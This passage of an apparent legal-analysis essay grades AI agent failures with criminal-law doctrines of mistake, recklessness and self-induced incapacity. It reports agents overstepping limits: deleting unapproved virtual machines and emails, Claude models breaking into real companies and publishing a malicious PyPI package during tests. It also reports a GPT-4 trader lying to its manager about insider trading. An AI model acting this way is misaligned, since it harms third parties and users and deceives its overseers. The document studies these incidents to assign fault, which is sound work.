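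Explicit rules seem to help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.98 on asking the user to confirm financial transactions, where its instructions specify which actions need confirmation. It scored 0.83 on a test of finishing a task without overwriting the user's own changes in the workspace, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The two tests differ in more than the presence of a rule, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

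### Reasonable compared with whom

These results are hard to judge without a standard for comparison. Rane proposes a reasonable human. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise suggests that regulators require a system to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation, partly because other practitioners can then testify about what they would have done. The comparison works well for the deleted home folders, since a competent programmer checks a path before permanently deleting it. It works less well where people and models have different abilities. No reasonable person would find a warning on line 8,000 of a log in the few seconds before a decision, but a model may have had that line in its context. Conversely, a model in its first session does not know which servers matter, while anyone who has worked at the firm for a year does.

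Comparing a model with others of its generation avoids this mismatch, but it raises an old question about what "reasonable" means. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) uses the example of a grocery store cleaning up a spill. A reasonable time could mean how long most stores take or how long a store ought to take. If the standard were whatever most models do, ignoring a written warning would be reasonable, because the models that Hu and colleagues tested did it most of the time. An American appeals court faced the same problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tugs of the day had none either, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. It is therefore better to treat other models as evidence of what was feasible than as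 the standard. If one model of similar ability regularly stops at the approval step, stopping was not too much to expect.

Professionals face a stricter standard than laymen. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from American agency law, which requires people who act on another's behalf to use any special skills they have. By that rule, an AI agent built for tax advice would have to meet a higher standard than a general chatbot that answers the same question. The paper argues that this could create a perverse incentive for large developers to avoid building specialised agents and leave them to weaker companies.

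The instructions that developers write for coding agents already serve as something like a professional code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes an instruction to ask before deleting files, dropping database tables or changing shared systems. The agent should also investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, since they may be the user's unfinished work. Such a code would apply to an incident in OpenAI's system card. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a server. Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on them. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them may have been lost. Any professional would have asked before deleting different machines. Since Sol had been given the right names and substituted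 others, it may even have been aware that the user might object, which would make it reckless.

All of these standards change as the technology improves. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that when a machine takes over a person's job, courts should judge its accidents by negligence rather than strict liability, so that the law does not discourage a safer replacement. Once machines are reliably safer than people, he would hold people to the machine's standard, so a human driver would be liable for a crash that an automated car would have avoided.

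The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a more gradual version. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his rule that an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all actors, human and AI, who do the same task. Suppose that people do 90% of a task and cause 10 harms per 1,000 attempts, while AI systems do the rest and cause 2 per 1,000. The average is 9.2, so a system that causes 5 harms per 1,000 attempts counts as reasonable. If AI systems do 90% of the work instead, the average falls to 2.8 and the same system no longer does.

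The rule compares rates, so it cannot grade a single act. A system with an excellent record can still delete a folder carelessly, and a particular harm done by a system with a poor record may be bad luck. The rule is more useful for deciding whether a system should be in service.

Khurdi's results show how fast the standard might change. The smallest model did damage on 7 of 20 tasks and the most capable on 1 of 20, although the models also differed in family and training. Newer models don't always do better, and GPT-5.6 scored worse on overwriting than the older model. OpenAI had tested its earlier models with extra cautionary prompts and dropped them for GPT-5.6, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. But a user who lost work to GPT-5.6 could fairly point out that the older model would have been less likely to overwrite it.

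When a better model appears, the standard rises and the older model falls below it overnight, though its ability to notice dangers has not changed. Hart's capacity condition resolves this difficulty. The older model's conduct is no worse than before, and the fault lies with a deployer that keeps it in a job it can no longer do to an acceptable standard. Several proposals apply the objective test to people for this reason. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would hold those who deploy AI to objective standards of care, and the "Reasonable Agent Standard" in *Acting with AI* (2026) concerns whether the developer designed the system to keep its user involved, rather than how careful the model was.

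### Two failures that "mistake" covers

DeepMind uses the word *mistake* both when an agent could not have known of a harm and when it could have known but did not look, two cases that the capacity condition separates.

| Case | Was the information available? | Could the agent have used it? | Provisional grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke at a funeral | no | yes | no fault |
| Agent E | only in part, and it looked | yes | no fault |
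| Agent D | yes, for 0.5 units | yes | slight negligence |
| Deleted home folders | yes, one command away | probably | negligence |
| Live database wiped by tests | probably, one command away | probably | negligence |
| Small model that never grasps the danger, even when told to check | yes | no | no fault for the model, perhaps negligence for the deployer |

An incident with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is harder to classify. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), OpenClaw purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. By her account, it had summarised its conversation history and lost her instruction to wait for approval. If so, it no longer had the instruction when it deleted the emails, and whether it was at fault for losing the instruction is a separate question about its earlier conduct.

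Agents in other studies fail in both ways. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten command-line agents. They tried to verify their work in 99.5% of cases, but when a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it only 49.4% of the time. These agents were already checking their work, so telling them to be more careful would probably achieve little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found nearly the opposite. In 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The evidence was therefore available but unused in about 63% of all failures. Some of those agents may have been unable to understand the evidence, so it is worth rerunning them with a reminder before calling them careless.

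An agent that lacks information needs better access to it, and one that lacks ability needs more training or an easier job. For an agent that has both and doesn't look, the simplest remedy may be to check automatically instead of leaving that choice to the agent. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested an automatic check that runs before a command takes effect and doesn't use a model. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly stopped 10% of valid ones. A developer could hardly argue that such a simple check was too burdensome. It would not have prevented the deletion of the home folders, however, because a command to delete one is valid.

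## Mistakes of fact and mistakes about the rules

The model that deleted users' home folders was wrong about where a path led. An agent can also know where a path leads but be wrong about whether it may delete what is there. In criminal law, a false belief about the facts can lower the grade of fault or remove fault altogether, but a false belief about the law usually does neither.

### What each kind of mistake excuses

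Section 2.04(1) of the *Model Penal Code* makes a mistake a defence if it negates the state of mind that the offence requires. Suppose a hunter mistakes a man for a deer and kills him. He did not knowingly kill a person, however foolish his error. If he thought the shape might be a man and fired anyway, he was reckless. If that never occurred to him but a careful hunter would have noticed the man's orange jacket, he was negligent. If nobody could have told the man from a deer, he was not at fault. So an unreasonable mistake can rule out knowledge, but only a reasonable one also rules out negligence.

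Under section 2.04(2), the defence also fails if the person would have been committing a crime had the facts been as he believed. A burglar who breaks into a house thinking it is a shop is still guilty of burgling a shop.

Ignorance of the criminal law is normally no defence, because under section 2.02(9) the prosecution does not have to show that the person knew, or should have known, that his conduct was an offence. The rule can be harsh. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), a federal prison guard carried a loaded pistol into a Manhattan club, believing that he was covered by New York's exemption of certain prison guards from its gun law. The trial judge initially agreed with him, but the state's highest court upheld his conviction by four votes to three. Oliver Wendell Holmes defended the rule in 1881, arguing that excusing ignorance would encourage it. The legal theorist Jerome Hall later argued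 that, without the rule, the law would mean whatever each defendant thought it meant.

The exceptions are narrow. Section 2.04(3) excuses a person who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that turns out to be wrong, for example in a court decision or advice from the body responsible for enforcing the statute. Advice from a private lawyer does not give the same protection. The US Supreme Court applied a similar principle in *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), where the chairman of a state commission had told witnesses that they could refuse to answer incriminating questions, although a statute had removed that right. The state then prosecuted them for refusing.

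A person may also have no fair chance to learn that a duty exists. Los Angeles once required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the city could not convict a resident who neither knew of the duty nor probably would have known of it. She had only lived there, which would not have prompted her to ask whether she had to register.

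Some crimes require the defendant to know of the legal duty. Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns, saying he believed that wages were not income. The offence required him to act "willfully", and in *Cheek v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court held that an honest misunderstanding of the tax code, even an unreasonable one, would be a defence. His view that the income tax was unconstitutional was not a defence, because someone who thinks a law is invalid still knows what it requires.

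A mistake about another branch of law can work like a mistake of fact. In *R v Smith* (1974), an English tenant damaged wall panels and floorboards that he had installed himself. Property law had made them the landlord's, but he believed they were his. He therefore did not intend to damage another person's property, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction.

### What the models took the three companies to be

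The question of mistake arose for AI agents in incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 that the company reviewed, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look for the data. But the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

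In all four runs that used Claude Opus 4.7, the model attacked the same company, whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software, after reading that a user at the fictional company would install a package of that name. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to gain further access. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet around it was simulated, partly because it did not recognise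 the certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, and partly because the date was 2026, though both the authorities and the date were genuine.

An internal research model's target machine shut down after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It assumed the neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

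Anthropic concluded in July that the models had "arguably reasonably" believed the systems were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it withdrew much of that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now found that their conduct showed biased reasoning and recklessness. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a third party after accidentally making its own target unreachable. That model had tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so did not work.

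### Whether the belief was reasonable

The models had good reason to expect a simulation, since the prompt told them they were in one and the people who build such exercises often add realistic detail. If the prompt makes an agent 99% sure of a simulation, and each genuine-looking sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a replica, then seven independent signs bring the odds to 128 to 99 that the internet is real. The signs may not be independent, because a builder who copies one certificate carefully will probably copy the rest, in which case seven signs count for little more than one. But there seems to be little reason to build working email providers, a payment page and strangers' security scanners for an exercise about one company's network, so each of those should have counted separately.

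Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise these signs by showing other copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest. Some of the gap may not be bias, because the original prompt gave the model a legitimate reason to discount what it saw and the copies hadn't seen that prompt. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the model could have noticed and didn't, which is enough for negligence.

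Recklessness requires awareness as well. Anthropic's researchers interrupted the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions after that. In one reply the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and when the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%. At the stakes assumed earlier for Astra's attacks, where the break-even chance was 0.5%, even a 1% chance would be too high to justify going ahead.

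The researchers also edited the transcript, adding signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the plan. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. When they added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by that route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have avoided targets that it was certain were real but accepted a considerable risk of hitting a real one, much as agent C did with the power line. Its mistake rules out knowledge but not recklessness, at least when it committed to the plan.

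The mistake explains more of the research model's conduct. When the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, it backed off in every replay. When they gave it a way to give up without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. It had also spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did systematically. But it read the results badly, labelling 31% of them as signs of a real system when a fresh copy labelled 66%, so it was probably negligent. Its decision to stop is weaker evidence of good character than it looked in July, since only 5.5% of replays from that point stopped within ten actions.

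Opus 4.7 reacted to different evidence because its mistake was about permission. Adding a registration record showing that the target was an established business made no difference, because the model already knew that. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut how often the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining access involved reading data rather than altering it. A direct prohibition in the prompt cut the rate to zero.

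| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | What stopped it in replays | Grade for attacking outsiders without their consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | a simulated internet | an explicit statement that the host was real | recklessness when it committed to the plan |
| Internal research model | other competitors' targets in a replica | a statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | negligence, perhaps recklessness |
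| Opus 4.7 | a real company taking part in the exercise | signs that it had no permission | recklessness |
| Early Opus 4.6 | machines belonging to the exercise | not tested | negligence, or recklessness if its brief doubts persisted |

These grades rest mainly on Anthropic's investigation of its own models, which used other AI models to classify most of the outputs. METR, the evaluation organisation that helped examine the Hugging Face attack, has agreed to investigate independently. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the questions. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, tools that translate its internal activations into words showed signs that it believed the environment was real. That would support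 a higher grade of fault, but these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests with live internet access, Mythos 5 sent deceptive emails to real people, although nobody had told it that it was offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The mistaken belief in a simulation appeared in these tests too, so the false prompt cannot be its only cause. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, an Italian news report, the rate of attacks did not fall when the Institute specified that there was a real person on the other side. This seems to conflict with the effect of Anthropic's one-line statement. The two may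 be compatible, because in Anthropic's later simulations Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided that the people on it were bots.

### What plays the part of law for an AI

Applying the rule on ignorance of the law to an agent requires deciding which of the standards it works under count as law. Statutes impose duties on people and companies, though they are the obvious candidate. The American computer-crime statute, for example, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", and specifically one who recklessly causes damage by doing so. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law-firm alert on the July incidents, that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They focus on the company's legal exposure, which could arise if it disables safeguards on a capable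 model that can still reach outside networks.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents. In high-stakes settings such as government, they want developers to build agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them to. They think current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so it is no longer necessary to translate statutes into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined doing for a few of them. This ability also weakens the usual excuse for not knowing the law, that nobody can be expected to have read every statute, because a model was probably trained on many of them and can look up the rest.

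A developer's published rules do a similar job in practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of companies that build on its models, and those instructions above users' requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is another example. Like a criminal code, these documents apply to every task, and neither the agent nor the person instructing it can set them aside. They also cover far more than statutes do, including much conduct that would be legal for a person.

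An operator's instructions are more like an owner's consent. If a homeowner lets a plumber into the kitchen, whether she also let him into the study is a question of fact about what she said and meant. The *Model Penal Code* treats trespass this way. A person commits it only if he knows he has no permission, and he has a defence if he reasonably believed the owner would have let him in.

An error about a particular case, such as what an operator said or who owns a server, is a mistake of fact. An error about a general question, such as whether a competition's organisers can authorise attacks on third parties, is a mistake about the rules. Opus 4.7's reasoning could be read either way. It relied on the target's name and on being able to reach the target from the exercise network. If it inferred that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers, it was wrong about a fact. If it assumed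 it was allowed to attack any machine it could reach, it was wrong about a rule, and the law would not excuse that mistake.

The model's answers to Anthropic's questions support the factual reading. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. This does little to reduce its fault, because a 25% chance of attacking an uninvolved company is higher than the risk agent C took, and the model could have stopped to ask.

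The model also knew the rule. At first it said in 75% of replies that it had authority to attack, but when the researchers asked who had granted that authority and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded in every reply that the authority did not. In replays of the attack, it raised ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. A defense like the one in *Lambert* would fail, because the model had the rule available and attacking a stranger's database is active conduct that gives reason to ask whether it is allowed.

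A model can know a rule and break it within minutes. The researchers told Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The instruction was still in its context, so the model had access to the rule. A person who carried on three steps after such a warning could hardly claim not to have heard it.

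### Conflicting instructions and false assurances

Suppose a company's standing instructions forbid its agent to send customer records outside the company, and a sales manager asks the agent to send the customer list to a mailing contractor. If the agent sends it because it wrongly thinks the contractor is a department of the company, it has made a mistake of fact and did not knowingly break the instruction. If it knows the contractor is an outside firm but thinks the latest instruction always prevails, it has made a mistake about how instructions rank. Whether that should excuse it depends on whether the developer has published a clear ranking. If there is one, the agent is in Marrero's position. If the published rules can fairly be read both ways, the fault is mainly the developer's.

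An agent that notices the conflict between its instructions can't plead either mistake. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the ban still applies, that sending the list gains 5 units, and that a wrongful disclosure loses 200. Sending the list at once has an expected value of 5 − 0.3 × 200 = −55 units. Asking someone with authority over both instructions loses 1 unit, but the agent can still send the list if the ban doesn't apply, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5 units. An agent that picks the convenient instruction without asking is reckless about whether it has permission.

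The same distinction applies to false assurances. A user might falsely tell an agent that a hospital has agreed to let him test its website for weaknesses. If the agent believes him, it is mistaken about a fact and does not know that it is trespassing. It may still be negligent if it could easily have asked for written confirmation, and it should ask for more evidence when a mistake could shut down a hospital than when it could only slow down a hobbyist's blog. The user is more at fault, because criminal law treats a person who uses an innocent agent to commit a crime as having committed it himself.

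If the user instead says that testing a public website never needs permission, he has given the agent bad legal advice, and he has no more authority to interpret the rules than a private lawyer has. If the developer made the same statement in its instructions, an agent that relied on it would resemble the witnesses in *Raley*, because the developer sets the rules. Anthropic's prompt was also a false assurance from the developer, but about a fact, the absence of an internet connection. It gave the models a real excuse at first, which weakened as the evidence of a connection grew.

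An operator's apparent authority can make the line between fact and law hard to draw. In *United States v. Barker* (1976), two men had broken into a psychiatrist's office because a White House consultant, Howard Hunt, led them to believe that the government had authorised it. An appeals court reversed their convictions, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons and the third dissented. The men were wrong about what the government had approved and about whether anyone in the White House could lawfully approve a burglary. An AI agent that receives an improper order through an official channel could easily make both errors.

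### A model that believes its fraud is legitimate

Shah and colleagues give the example of a trading model whose training led it to honestly believe that its insider trading is legitimate. They count this as misalignment, even though the model does not think it is doing wrong.

A human trader with the same belief would rarely escape conviction. If he knew he was trading on confidential company information and thought this was allowed, his mistake was about the law. Under American securities law, a person who proves that he did not know of the regulation he broke cannot be imprisoned for breaking it, but he can still be convicted and fined. The trader would have a much better defence if he had believed the information was already public, because that is a mistake of fact. Likewise, someone who tells investors a falsehood he believes to be true does not intend to defraud them, but someone who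 knowingly lies to them does, even if he thinks lying to investors is acceptable.

One can test whether a model really holds such a belief. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 acted as a trader in a simulated firm that disapproved of insider trading. The model received an inside tip while under pressure to improve its results. It traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs, and then usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. Hiding the reason suggests that it knew the trade was forbidden, so it could not plead ignorance of the rule. One would expect a model that believed its trades were legitimate to explain them openly. But openness would not prove an honest belief, since a model may disclose a trade it knows is wrong because it has learned that nobody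 objects.

The law and DeepMind reach the same result here for different reasons. Holmes's worry about encouraging ignorance applies little to a model, which does not choose what it learns, though a developer does. Hall's argument applies more directly. If a model's conduct were classified by the model's own view of the rules, the model would appear more innocent the more its training had distorted that view. DeepMind's reason is that training produced the false belief, so correcting it means changing the training.

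Criminal law and DeepMind's test of intrinsic reasons differ when training produces a false belief about facts. In criminal law, the origin of a mistake of fact doesn't matter, so long as the person held it honestly and, for negligence, reasonably, but under DeepMind's test it matters a great deal. Anthropic suggests that its models may be inclined to think they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on a mock website or application by reasoning, correctly, that the site or application was only simulated. Anthropic found no single root cause. But another version of the model trained on more exercises in respecting limits, some of which rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. On a scale where 1 is best, that version scored a median of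 2 for biased reasoning, against 4 for the released version.

On that evidence, the PyPI attack had two causes. The model was falsely told in its prompt that it was offline, and it tended to explain away signs that this was false. Correcting the prompt would probably have prevented the attack, and on Anthropic's July account, which stressed the false prompt, the attack would be a mistake in DeepMind's sense. The September findings make it at least partly misalignment, because the same tendency appeared in the UK tests, where the model had not been told that it was offline. This incident called for fixing both the prompt and the training, and a developer that recorded only one label would fix one or the other.

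## Fault for an incapacity the agent brought on itself

If OpenClaw had already lost its user's instruction when it deleted her emails, any fault of its own lay in how it lost the instruction.

In criminal law, this problem arises most often with drunk defendants. A court normally looks at the defendant's state of mind when he did the harm, and someone who is drunk enough may be aware of very little, even though he chose to drink.

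### Drink, seizures and sleep

Yaffe (2012), in *Intoxication, Recklessness and Negligence*, imagines three passengers who each take someone else's suitcase from an airport carousel. The first realises that it may well not be his and takes it anyway, so he is reckless. The second is in a hurry and doesn't check, so he is negligent. The third doesn't realise his mistake because he drank too much on the plane. He is no more aware of the risk than the hurried passenger, but American law usually treats him like the reckless one.

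Under section 2.08(2) of the *Model Penal Code*, if a person fails to notice a risk because of "self-induced intoxication", and would have noticed it sober, his unawareness is "immaterial" to a charge that requires recklessness. Intoxication is self-induced if he knew, or should have known, that what he took tends to intoxicate, so the rule would not cover a passenger whose soda a flight attendant had secretly laced with vodka. Drunkenness can still disprove purpose or knowledge, so someone too drunk to realise that he was killing a person is guilty of manslaughter rather than murder.

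English law takes a similar view. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), a man who had taken drugs and alcohol attacked people in a pub and then the police, and said he had not known what he was doing. The House of Lords upheld his convictions for assault, reasoning that getting into that state was itself reckless. Defendants could still rely on intoxication when charged with crimes that require a specific intent, such as murder. The Law Commission's *Intoxication and Criminal Liability* (1993) describes the subject as a direct clash between basic principles of liability and social policy. Some American states have gone further. Montana required jurors to ignore voluntary intoxication even when deciding whether a killing was purposeful or knowing, and the US Supreme Court upheld that rule by five votes to four in *Montana v. Egelhoff* (1996).

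In *People v. Decina* (1956), a driver who knew that he had epileptic seizures had one at the wheel, lost control of the car, and killed four children. New York's highest court let the charge stand because he had chosen to drive knowing that a seizure might come, so it did not matter whether he was aware of anything during the seizure. A Kentucky court had been less willing to base guilt on an earlier choice in *Fain v. Commonwealth* (1879). A man who became violent when woken had gone to sleep with a gun in the public room of a hotel, and he killed someone when he was woken. The court thought he was reckless to fall asleep there armed if he knew this about himself, but it knew of no law that punished him for it.

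Lawyers in continental Europe discuss such cases under the doctrine of *actio libera in causa*, an action free in its cause. According to Dimock (2013), Enlightenment philosophers developed it to hold people responsible for acts that were not free at the time but were free in their causes. Most Western legal systems now accept some version of it.

### Robinson's case for grading the earlier choice

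Lawmakers have three main ways to deal with the earlier fault. They can treat the defendant as reckless even though he lacked awareness, as the Code does. They can grade his fault by what he foresaw when he made the earlier choice. Or they can make it a separate offence to get into a dangerous state.

*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) argues that substitution is both too lenient and too harsh. Suppose a man knows that he always beats his wife when he comes home drunk, and one night he drinks heavily in order to kill her. He is too drunk to know what he is doing when he kills her, so the Code treats the killing as manslaughter, although he planned a murder. If another man kills his wife while drunk, having had no reason to expect that he would be violent, the Code also treats that as manslaughter, although getting drunk on purpose does not show that he foresaw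 any particular harm.

Hawaii rejected the Code's rule on similar grounds. According to the official commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature, the rule equates becoming drunk with disregarding the risks of what one later does, and Judge Learned Hand, who advised on the Code, thought it "devoid of principle". Yaffe notes that the rule may also count the same fault twice. Because the passenger chose to drink, a court compares him with a sober person and finds him negligent, then raises negligence to recklessness for the same reason. Yaffe still defends the rule under certain conditions, some of which depend on facts about intoxication that researchers have not yet established.

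Robinson would let the defendant keep any defence he has for the later act, and ask separately what he intended or foresaw when he caused the condition. Suppose someone starts a forest fire so that he will have to burn his enemy's field as a firebreak to save a town. Burning the field is the right thing to do once the fire is spreading, and denying him the defence would only discourage him from saving the town. But he started the fire in order to destroy the field, so he is guilty of destroying it purposely. If he was only aware that someone might have to burn it, he is guilty of destroying it recklessly. By the same rule, the man who drank in order to kill is a murderer, and the one who had no reason to expect violence may not be guilty of any homicide.

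Proof is harder under this rule. A jury can often infer a person's intent from the act itself, but here it would have to work out what he expected hours earlier about something he had not yet done. Robinson concedes this and considers presuming recklessness unless the defendant disproves it, though he thinks the Supreme Court's rulings on the burden of proof may forbid that. He is less worried that jurors would find the rule too complicated, because research attributes much of jurors' confusion to jargon and to long instructions that judges only read aloud.

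Theorists also disagree about whether the agent's earlier fault in getting drunk matters. Husak's *Intoxicants and Culpability* argues that one can almost always judge a drunk offender by his culpability at the time of the offence. Tiffany's *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* (2025) objects that substituting the earlier fault for fault at the time of the offence breaks the principle that fault and act must coincide, and that tracing accounts of moral responsibility have the same defect. Dimock argues that neither approach justifies the present rules.

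Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical problem here. He assesses a person's culpability at each time he acts. A driver like Decina, who sets off without his medicine knowing that he may have a seizure and kill someone, is culpable when he sets off and not during the seizure. He would be just as culpable if the seizure never came. This seems to avoid Tiffany's objection, because the driver is aware of the risk when he decides to drive, and nobody has to transfer that awareness to the crash. Robinson's version is more open to the objection, since it still holds the driver liable for the deaths. Most theorists nevertheless share his general approach. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, observes that courts usually bar a defence that the defendant contrived, whereas most theorists would allow it and punish the contriving.

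If causing harm after incapacitating oneself is a separate offence, courts need not pretend that the defendant was aware of the risk or look for evidence that he foresaw it earlier. In Germany, someone who gets so drunk that he is not responsible for his actions and then causes harm can be imprisoned for up to five years. The English scholars J. C. Smith and Glanville Williams proposed a similar offence of "Dangerous Intoxication", but a law-reform committee rejected it. Robinson objects that such offences don't distinguish someone who planned the harm from someone who never foresaw it.

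### How an agent loses an instruction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches the limit, the software that runs the agent replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called *compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the shorter version omits no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. By default, the model usually writes this shorter version of its own work.

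Summaries tend to keep the task and lose the restrictions on it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and AI agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the email incident. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a scripted message to carry on, which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

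In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after one compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. When a summary omitted the rule, one model broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen restored the rule to the same summary, that model never broke it. Under the Code's rule, a jury has to imagine what a drunk defendant would have noticed sober. Chen could test the equivalent question for a model, which gives much better evidence than any court has about the defendant.

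The comparison with drink is also limited because an agent that has forgotten a rule keeps its general judgement. Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of common safety norms by only 6. The models still refused to disclose a customer's social security number, for example. An agent that has lost an instruction therefore has a good excuse for emailing an outside lawyer but a poor one for wiping a live database.

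Much of the loss came from the design of the software. Compaction caused no extra violations when Chen put the rule in the system message, the operator's standing text that many programs preserve, but it raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule came as a user's instruction. Cutting the summary's word limit from 300 to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. The agent usually wrote the summary, but it did not choose the word limit or when compaction happened.

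### Grading the inbox case at two moments

Suppose that an agent like the one in the inbox experiment writes its own summary, and that the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies Wang and colleagues observed. Suppose also that an unapproved deletion has a 10% chance of destroying something the user needs, a loss of 200 units, and that copying her instruction into the summary is a loss of 0.1 units.

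| What the agent expects as it writes the summary | Credence |
|---|---|
| The summary will omit the instruction | 75% |
| If so, it will later delete emails without approval | 37% |
| If the summary keeps the instruction, it will do so anyway | 8% |
| Overall, it will delete emails without approval | 30% |
| The user will lose something she needs | 3% |

The 37% and 8% are rough, since they come from 28 of 75 sessions and 2 of 25. The expected loss is 3% of 200, or 6 units. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction just after compaction, deletions fell to 13%, which would reduce the expected loss to 2.6. The agent could therefore avoid about 3.4 units of expected loss by giving up 0.1. If it saw this and did nothing, it was reckless about deleting emails without approval, much as agent C was about the outage. Even if it had been certain that it would lose the instruction, it would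 have put the chance of an unapproved deletion at only 37%, so it would still have been no more than reckless about the harm. Robinson makes the same point about people who get drunk on purpose.

The later moment is different. In one of the sessions, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads this might put the chance that the user wants to approve each deletion at 1%. The expected loss from going ahead is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 200 = 0.2 units, so if asking the user would itself cause a loss of 0.5 units, the agent is not at fault for not asking. If the summary had left it unclear whether the user wanted to approve each deletion, and the agent had put the chance at 20%, the expected loss would have been 4 units and going ahead would have been reckless.

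The three legal approaches treat different versions of this agent as follows.

| What happened when the history was compressed | Substitution, as in the Code | Grading the earlier choice | Separate offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent omitted the instruction so that it would later delete freely | recklessness | purpose | yes |
| It expected to lose the instruction and did nothing | recklessness | recklessness | yes |
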